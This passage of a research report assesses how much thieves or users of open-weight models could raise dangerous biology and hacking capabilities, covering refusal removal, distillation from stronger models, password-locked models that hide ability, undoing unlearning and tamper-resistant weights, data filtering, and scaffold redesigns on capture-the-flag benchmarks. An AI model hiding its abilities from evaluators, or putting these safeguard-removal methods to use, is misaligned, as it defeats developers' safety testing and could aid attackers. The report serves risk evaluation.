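Removing refusals and adding web browsing had helped in biology but made little difference in hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, guessed at answers or dropped promising approaches too early, not because it lacked security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the released model extensively in these general skills, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that some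 extra practice at hacking added little.

OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger internal model, a precursor of o3. In another experiment, it had gpt-oss propose several next actions at every step and choose the best one. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts would eventually have worked, but slowly. If attempts were independent, the pass@k formula given earlier would apply. A model that fails once, however, often fails again in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a version with an extra exponent:

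pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

An α below 1 means that each new attempt adds less than an independent one would. For example, if p is 7% and α is 0.5 (invented values), 367 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones (the square root of 367), and the chance of at least one success is about 75%. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a curve fitted to their own data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They call this estimate naive, and it extrapolates far beyond the number of attempts they ran.

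A well-funded attacker could make 367 attempts when using its own computers to search published code for flaws, but probably not against a live system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured larger benefits from extra compute in newer models, so the small benefit in gpt-oss may not be typical.

### What the team did not try

Wallace and colleagues admit that a real adversary might get more out of the model. Their training sets were small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolds with a browser or a terminal, although other researchers had got better results with scaffolds that keep track of progress and hand parts of a task to other copies of the model. They also did no further pretraining, which an adversary might use to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the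 original training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) finds that in protein models such filters are "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, since it wanted to release the model it was testing. It asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

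METR made 17 of these and marked six as urgent. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published review. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

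METR's most consequential requests concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. METR thought this test could therefore determine whether OpenAI classified a model as High. It asked OpenAI to check the test's reliability and to train the model on material more like the test. OpenAI corrected a fault that had inflated earlier scores, reran all the models and added the training material. In response to other urgent requests, it described the assumed adversary more clearly, separated refusals from genuine failures, and published results for extra inference compute.

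OpenAI did not adopt all of the reviewers' recommendations. One reviewer recommended sampling several answers and keeping the best one on all the evaluations, which would have tested the effect of inference compute more fully. OpenAI expected little further gain, so it did this only in part. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted eight of METR's 17 recommendations, though METR understands OpenAI to claim nine.

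METR says OpenAI only partly met one of its six urgent requests, which was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or explain how it had set them. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the margin M. They know that the fine-tuned model scored at or below o3 overall and that OpenAI placed o3 below High, but not by how much.

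METR was also not asked to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights, though it might intend no harm. The same could happen if stolen weights spread widely.

### Why a stronger model might respond differently

The fine-tuned gpt-oss probably fell only slightly short of OpenAI's High threshold in biology. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold, and the fine-tuned model came near o3 on several tests. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. A model that scored a few points higher than gpt-oss before fine-tuning might have reached the threshold with the same gain from fine-tuning.

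The gap was much larger in hacking. No model could complete a single cyber range scenario unaided, so a gain of four points on capture-the-flag challenges made no practical difference. Gpt-oss failed because it managed time and tools badly, which practice on security puzzles does not fix quickly. But a later model that handles long tasks well may mainly lack specialised practice, which an adversary can supply. A thief who trained gpt-oss directly on the range would also have had no successes to reward at first, whereas a model that already succeeds once in twenty attempts would produce some.

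The small gains are consistent with the evidence from DeepSeek's models that heavy post-training uses up the easy improvements. Smaller models with less of this training still have room to improve. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model built for ordinary security work. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on two tests of threat intelligence, the analysis of attacks and weaknesses, by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points. Its mathematics score also rose, from 33.1% to 43.3%, so much of the benefit was probably better general reasoning, which leading developers already train for.

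### Training on a stronger model's answers

Someone who steals a model can later fine-tune it on the outputs of newer, stronger models. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested how much an older model can gain this way. They took versions of four open-weight models that no longer refused requests and fine-tuned them on a stronger model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. Then they compared the models' written answers on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. Because the models had already stopped refusing before the experiment, any improvement had to come from better answers rather than fewer refusals.

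They measured how much of the distance to the stronger model the weaker one had made up:

share of gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W),

where W is the weak model's original score, F its score after fine-tuning, and S the strong model's score. If the weak model scored 2, the strong one 4 and the fine-tuned one 2.8, the share would be 40%.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, recovered 24.7%. Training on textbooks or on the weak model's own answers helped little or made things worse, so the gain depended on the stronger teacher and not just on extra training. Training on the teacher's general biology answers recovered only 16.9% of the gap, so the improvement came from more than imitating the teacher's style.

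When Kaunismaa and colleagues replaced the teacher with the newer Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the original gap, compared with 50.9% in a separate experiment that used openly harmful material from the older teacher. A system with strict filters on the teacher's output produced about as large a gain as an unfiltered one.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. The AI model that graded the answers agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better in 88% of cases, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, and nobody tested the answers in a laboratory. The top of the scale is also Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance, not a level known to be dangerous, so a model that closes 71.1% of the gap may still be far from able to help a real attacker.

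The results nevertheless show one way G could grow after a theft. If someone steals the best model in the world, there is no better model to train it with at first, but a year later the thief may be able to buy access to one from the same developer. This probably works best when the stolen model has fallen well behind. OpenAI saw almost no improvement when it trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's solutions, perhaps because gpt-oss was already close to that model's level. But hacking puzzles and chemistry questions differ enough that there could be other explanations.

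### Models that start closer to the line

When OpenAI published the gpt-oss study, it considered every model it had evaluated meaningfully below its High threshold for hacking. A year later, its GPT-5.6 Sol was at High but below Critical, the next threshold up, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). For a developer with such a model, the relevant margin is how far the model is below Critical.

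OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for security professionals, gives a rough idea of how well that margin holds. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that it responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in OpenAI's tests, compared with 1.5% for Sol, and still only reached High. Its skills improved unevenly. The Next Web notes that it did worse than plain Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. On a test of exploiting flaws, a version of Sol for defenders did best at the standard length. This is weaker evidence than the gpt-oss study because OpenAI built the model to be useful to defenders, not to be as dangerous as possible.

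Open-weight models have also moved closer to the frontier. Guerra's team found the ones it tested "quite comparable" to frontier models in ability, though she stresses that getting information from a model is only a small step towards a biological attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot acknowledges its Kimi K3 trails the best closed models but claims frontier-level results in some categories. For example, Moonshot says K3 beat Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though that is not a test of hacking. If K3 or a successor also matched Sol in hacking, it would have High-level ability when downloaded, and removing its refusals would be enough to make that ability available.

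## Experiments on restoring abilities that developers removed or suppressed

A model may fail a test of dangerous skills because it never learned them, because it refuses to use them, or because its developer tried to remove them after training. The difference hardly matters while the model stays on the developer's servers, since the user gets no useful answer in any of these cases, but it matters a great deal to a thief. If the model never learned a skill, the thief has to train it, which takes suitable material and may not work. Refusals are easy to remove, as the gpt-oss experiments showed. How hard it is to restore a removed skill depends on whether the developer erased it or only hid it.

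*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers a representative set of questions well. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A request to translate French is reasonable, but a request with a French dictionary attached is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. Evaluators can therefore never prove by prompting alone that a model lacks an ability, since they may have missed the right prompt. A thief can also fine-tune the model, and even one that possesses no dangerous ability in this sense may need only a little fine-tuning to become dangerous.

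### Abilities hidden behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability. Few natural examples exist, so they trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the question contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on others, in some cases even when each subject had its own password.

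The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed below what the password would have unlocked, no matter how many the researchers used. Without any good examples, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but did badly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely answered correctly.

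These locks were probably easier to undo than a real hidden ability would be to recover, because the researchers had trained the models specifically to do the hidden task well. They had also added the locks late, by fine-tuning finished models. In a toy experiment with tiny models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo. That was still not much data, but the result suggests that when a developer intervenes matters.

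### Knowledge removed after training

Developers can try to remove a finished model's knowledge of one subject through unlearning, which is further training meant to leave the rest of its knowledge intact. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the results on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Random guessing scores about 25%.

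They then tried to bring the knowledge back, either with specially designed prompts or by tampering, which means changing the model's weights or internal signals. These are the results for four of the eight methods:

| Model | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
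| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Every method that had left the model generally useful lost more than 30 points of its effect under attack. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held up much better, but the TAR models could barely produce fluent text, so they would have little value to a thief or a developer.

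Representation rerouting shows how unlearning can lead a developer to overestimate its margin. Suppose the danger threshold were 50% on this test (an invented figure). Evaluators who tried only prompts would reach 28% and report a margin of 22 points. A thief who fine-tuned the model would reach 66%. In terms of the inequality, E is 2 points and G is 40, so G − E is 38, which exceeds the reported margin. Evaluators who had also fine-tuned the model would have found no margin.

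Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should use fine-tuning to test whether suppressed abilities can be restored. On 64 of the 65 models they tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The models were all versions of one small model, tested with multiple-choice questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a frontier model. But 128 examples is so few that the number needed for fine-tuning would have to rise enormously before it stopped a serious thief.

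### Weights built to resist retraining

TAR is one of a growing number of defences that try to make released weights hard to retrain. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen of these defences and found two strategies. Some try to stop harmful training from having any effect. Others let the training make the model compliant but cause it to ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

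In every case, the developer has to guess what the attacker will do. TAR, for example, simulates short attacks during training and rewards the model for withstanding them. An attacker who has the finished weights can then train for longer than the developer assumed.

Zloczower and colleagues tested this with six defences on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each step. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to someone making a harmful request.

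The score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference after three rounds of training. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

Results on other models were mixed. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was much worse at general tests to begin with (0.425 against 0.664). On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.241 while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. This was at least a partial success for the defence, because the attacker's more compliant model was also much less capable.

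The researchers ran each attack only once, with one set of data, and did not adapt it to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The researchers also cannot say whether VAA would have withstood a fourth or later round on Zephyr.

Defences against fine-tuning generally perform worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make undoing it laborious.

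### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also filter a subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and there is no knowledge to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in part of the work used a small model to check the flagged ones. The filtering removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and used less than 1% of the training compute. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

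The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of threats, but it quickly undid one of the defences added after training.

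At $2 per chip-hour, the 10,000-step attack would still cost only roughly $70, since it took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

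Filtering did not stop the models from making good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave them one. A thief could therefore connect a filtered model to a library or search engine to supply some of the knowledge it lacked. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped against this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

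How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. But a real project involves knowing what to look for and combining many sources. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether a large model with a search tool but no background knowledge can match a knowledgeable one on complex tasks.

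### How much data it takes to teach the subject again

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

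A factor of 7,000 looks enormous beside the compute-equivalent gains of 5 to 20 discussed earlier, but it measures how little the model knows and not how much it costs to teach. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the cost of teaching. They fine-tuned filtered models on medical papers and counted how many tokens it took until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tried a stronger defence, which filters the data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, deliberately makes the model worse at medicine. For models with about a billion parameters, they found:

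| Defence | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 million |

In the largest model tested, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of training data to undo suppression applied during pretraining, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed to undo document filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it seems to grow with model size. Document filtering alone did not become harder to undo as models grew, since it took 0.13 million tokens in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about the length of fifteen or twenty books, or 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

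These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, apparently mainly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers, which partly involves picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the most efficient training settings for the attacker. Neither study's numbers measure how much material would restore the ability to help with a real weapon.

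Filtering may have no lasting effect if the thief has the data that the developer left out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this from a 3-billion-parameter model that reads protein sequences instead of text. Filtering clearly weakened the model's predictions about viral proteins, but after further training on the withheld data, there was no measurable gap between it and a model trained on unfiltered data.

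### What the defences do to the margin

Refusals do not count towards the margin, so defences that only protect refusals do not widen it. Some developers' rules also require testing without safeguards. Unlearning can do harm if the developer tests the model afterwards, assumes from the low score that the ability is gone, and relaxes the model's security. It is safer to count an unlearned ability as present until the developer has tried and failed to restore it.

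Filtering lowers B, the ability of the bare model, but it also leaves more for a thief to regain, so the margin widens only if good training material is hard to get. A small criminal group may struggle to assemble that material, but a state with a weapons programme already employs people who could write it. The material may also become easier to get after the theft if the thief can train the stolen model on a newer model's answers, a method Kaunismaa and colleagues used.

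Filtering also has to happen before or during pretraining, which is a drawback for a developer deciding whether to pause. A company that stops with an unfiltered model on its servers would have to train a new model from scratch on filtered data. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming and security knowledge that customers pay for. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, and add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity.

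None of these experiments shows a defence that holds at frontier scale. Their language models had at most about 8 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The closest thing to a frontier test is gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues interpret the published results as showing that OpenAI's filter was ineffective. Other developers say they filter too, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that the details and effectiveness of their methods are not public. The institute, which took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study, still ranks training-data curation among the most important techniques for open-weight models, but warns that no current method offers a hard guarantee.

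## Experiments that change the software around a fixed model

Unlearning and data filtering change what is in the weights. A thief can also leave the weights unchanged and write a better scaffold, which takes a programmer but no training run.

A language model by itself only produces text. In a typical hacking test, the scaffold sends the model a description of the task, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. This repeats until the model submits the right answer or reaches a limit. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced a popular set of such tests, explains that capture-the-flag tasks usually require trial and error. In one of its examples, a version of GPT-3.5 searches for a file in a copy of a disk, doesn't find it, and repeats the search with an option that includes subfolders. The model received no training between the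 two searches, only the output of the first.

The weights determine how likely each output is for a given input. A scaffold can therefore get different results from the same weights by changing the input, or by generating more outputs and checking them. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier Google DeepMind finding that models can often produce the correct next action but don't rank it first. A second attempt, or an error message after the first, can be enough to get that action.

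Tools let the model run programs and read files. The scaffold's memory determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. Some scaffolds make the model write a plan before it acts. Others divide a job among several copies of the model, as Google's CodeMender does when it looks for flaws in software. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026), CodeMender calls the model many times to follow different paths through a program and to find and confirm flaws, and sub-agents then produce a combined report.

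### How scores on InterCode rose

InterCode's hacking set has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. In the original 2023 test, GPT-4 solved 40 of them. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. EnIGMA, a scaffold with special interactive tools, solved 72 of 100 in September 2024. That December, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85, or 95%. The groups excluded different tasks as broken or unsuitable, so their success rates are only roughly comparable.

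The groups also used different models, but Turtayev and colleagues ran enough combinations to separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it, at least for OpenAI's models. Their basic agent closely followed InterCode's original design.

| Agent | Model | Attempts per task | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
| Basic | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
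| Basic | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Basic | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Redesigned | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| Redesigned | GPT-4o, with o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 |

With GPT-4o as the model for both, the redesigned agent solved 79 tasks in up to five attempts, while the basic agent solved 43 in up to ten. The redesign led to at least 36 more solved tasks without any change to the weights. When the newer o1-preview wrote the plan, the redesigned agent solved only two more.

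The changes were fairly simple. The basic agent was shown only its last five actions and the first 500 characters of each result, and it had to stop after ten actions. The new one was shown its whole history, with up to 3,500 characters per result, and could take 30 actions. Turtayev and colleagues installed missing programs that the model had tried to use. They also had the model write down a thought before each action, a method called ReAct, and make a plan partway through. When they removed one improvement at a time, the agent solved three to eight fewer tasks. The largest drop came from removing the feature that kept its commands in a valid format. A more elaborate method, which explored several approaches in parallel, did no better than the simple design.

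Memorised answers may account for some of these scores. When Turtayev and colleagues told the agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those took only one or two turns and were probably easy. In another run, the agent used a web address from a different task, which it had no obvious way of knowing. Turtayev and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training data included part of the task set. But memorisation would also raise the basic agent's score, so it doesn't easily explain a gain of 36 tasks.

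Newer models have also raised scores a great deal. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 of 76 InterCode tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports 74 out of 76 on a set of "easy" hacking tasks that is probably the same one, judging by its size. Google may have improved its scaffold between these tests, so the rise from 37% to 97% may not be due to the models alone. Still, these results are a reason not to credit scaffolds with all of the rise in InterCode scores from 29% to 95% within a year.

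### Five improvements for less than $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, measured how much an adversary could improve one model on a small budget. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, with a scaffold from New York University. They assumed an adversary with no help from a stronger model or human experts and only eight hours on a single H100 chip. Renting the chip for that time cost less than $36.

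They removed ten broken tasks from InterCode, used 54 of the rest for development and kept 36 for the final test. With one attempt per task and up to 20 rounds of commands and responses, the unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks on average. They then tried five ways to improve it. The percentages below are calculated from the average numbers of failed tasks they report.

| Method | What the adversary does | Share of the 36 test tasks solved |
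|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Starts each unsolved task again, up to 10 attempts | From 58% to 81% |
| More rounds | Allows 30 rounds in an attempt instead of 20 | From 55% to 58% |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model write advice to itself after each failure, up to 10 attempts | From 55% to 81% |
| Self-training | Fine-tunes the model on 33 of its own successful solutions | From 55% to 53–54% |
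| Workflow refinement | Has the model rewrite part of its own scaffold and keeps the best version | From 55% to 63% |

The starting point is 58% in one row and 55% in the others, apparently because Wei and colleagues averaged different sets of runs.

In the main result, the adversary can improve the agent's score by more than 40% within the eight hours. This gain is relative, from 58% to at least 81%. The budget allows more attempts than the table shows, up to 33 ordinary ones or 15 rounds of prompt refinement.

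The later attempts add much less than the early ones, because the model fails some tasks every time. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores often follow a curve of the form

score = exp(−c / k^b),

where k is the number of attempts and c and b are positive constants. Their own counts fit this curve well with c at about 0.54 and b at about 0.4. On that fit, going from one attempt to ten adds 23 points, going from ten to twenty adds about 4, and all 33 attempts would bring the score to about 87%. The last two figures are extrapolations from ten attempts on only 36 tasks.

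Wei and colleagues consider prompt refinement the most dangerous of the five methods. After a failure, the model reads the record of its attempt and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. This adds only one step per attempt. But in their counts, prompt refinement was never a full task ahead of plain repetition after the same number of attempts. It started from a slightly worse set of runs, which hides some of its benefit, but most of the improvement seems to come from trying again.

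The results for self-training are inconsistent. Wei and colleagues write that a model trained for five passes over its own solutions consistently beat the original on new tasks, but their failure counts show no improvement. After ten passes, the trained model also got stuck repeating itself on twice as many tasks. Self-training changes the weights, so it belongs with fine-tuning. Workflow refinement doesn't change the weights, and it did help, partly because the new scaffold eliminated the old one's failures to parse the model's output. Each new version took about two chip-hours to test, so the adversary had enough compute for only about three.

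These gains count against a developer's margin only to the extent that its evaluators had not already tried the methods behind them. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task when it tested o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The British and American government institutes that tested o1 before its release allowed ten attempts and up to 100 rounds. Most of the 23-point gain from repetition would therefore already be included in E, the evaluators' own improvement. None of these tests used prompt refinement or workflow refinement, so any gain those methods add beyond repetition would count against the margin.

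### Harder tasks

Wei and colleagues also used two harder benchmarks: NYU CTF, with 200 university-level tasks, and Cybench, with 40 tasks from professional competitions. They tried only repeated attempts and extra rounds on these, so the study can't show whether the other three methods work on harder tasks. Repeated attempts raised scores on all three benchmarks, with diminishing returns. Extra rounds barely helped. In a single attempt, going from 10 rounds to 30 raised the number of tasks solved from about 5 to about 7 out of 200 on NYU CTF, and from 2 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench.

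This may be because most of the attempts that lasted longer failed in a different way. On NYU CTF, as the limit rose, the number of tasks on which the agent ran out of rounds, with no more specific cause of failure, fell from 131 to about 73. But the number of failures from output in the wrong format rose from 14 to about 61, and the number of tasks in which the conversation became too long for the model to process rose from 13 to 32.

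A different scaffold gave similar results for models of this size. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran two general-purpose 32-billion-parameter models in an improved version of EnIGMA. The models solved 66% and 68% of InterCode but only 4.7% of NYU CTF, and 5% and 10% of Cybench. Zhuo and colleagues argue that scaffolds like EnIGMA work well only with frontier models, because most open models lack the planning and tool use these scaffolds require. When they fine-tuned one of the two models on 9,464 simulated solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-V3, its score rose to 13.5% on NYU CTF and 17.5% on Cybench. On the hard tasks, the original models seem to have lacked skills that a scaffold could not supply.

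An agent with a redesigned scaffold in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) solved 18 of the 200 NYU tasks (9%), compared with 8 for the benchmark's own baseline. When a baseline is this low, more than doubling the score can still leave a model far from any plausible danger threshold.

All these models are weak by the standards of 2026. If Zhuo and colleagues are right that scaffolds need a capable model, a stolen frontier model might gain more on hard tasks than a 32-billion-parameter one did. AISI's measurements of newer models with large token budgets also suggest this.

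### Targets that remember

Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues call a target "non-stateful" if the attacker can reset it to its original condition or has many identical copies. One example is a program file on the attacker's own computer. If an attempt to take it apart fails, the attacker can try again with an untouched copy, as often as money allows. Guessing the password behind a stolen hash (a scrambled version of the password) is similar, since nobody sees the wrong guesses.

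A "stateful" target keeps a record of what the attacker has done. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block the address that sent it a suspicious request. Even when an attack continues, the defenders may be watching more closely. Against a stateful target, k in the pass@k formula is therefore 1, and the attacker has to do as well as possible on the first attempt.

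This removes the two most effective methods in the Princeton study, repeated attempts and prompt refinement. The remaining scaffold changes are extra rounds, which added about 3 points on the InterCode test, and workflow refinement, which added about 8. The gains from extra rounds stopped at about 40 rounds. Even these figures may be too high for a live target, since the test machines didn't lock the agent out after mistakes.

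An attacker can partly get around the limit. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers information about a target, builds a copy of it and practises on the copy. This works best when the target runs standard software that anyone can install. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can also get a thousand attempts by trying a thousand companies once each, even if every company remembers the attempt against it.

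Many real operations involve both kinds of target. Searching a popular program for an unknown flaw happens on the attacker's own computers, where making 33 attempts is as easy as making one. Breaking into a particular hospital or power company and moving through its network happens on machines that keep logs. Cheap inference compute therefore helps a thief much more with the first stage, which also provides the clear signal of success that repeated attempts need. Finding a flaw can then make the single live attempt much more likely to work.

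### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest recent example of a scaffold's effect comes from a harmless field. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, its word for scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

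| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The model can carry notes from one turn to the next, but it has to select what to write in them. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

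The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. More inference compute would therefore have been a poor substitute for fixing the memory. The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved at the same effort, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

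OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves but not the plan behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

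Newer models also account for much of the progress here. Many reports, including The Next Web's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web has since noted that those scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so changing the model added about 55 points. Changing the harness then added about 37 more.

The 37-point gain doesn't predict how much a better scaffold would help with hacking. The games reward a player for remembering what it has learned over many turns, so a harness that handles memory badly lowers scores more than usual. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A long network intrusion also depends on memory, but the gain there could be larger or smaller. The narrower lesson for safety tests is that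 a competent evaluator with good reasons for its design can choose a scaffold that hides more than a third of a model's possible score.

### Whether developers already have the better scaffold

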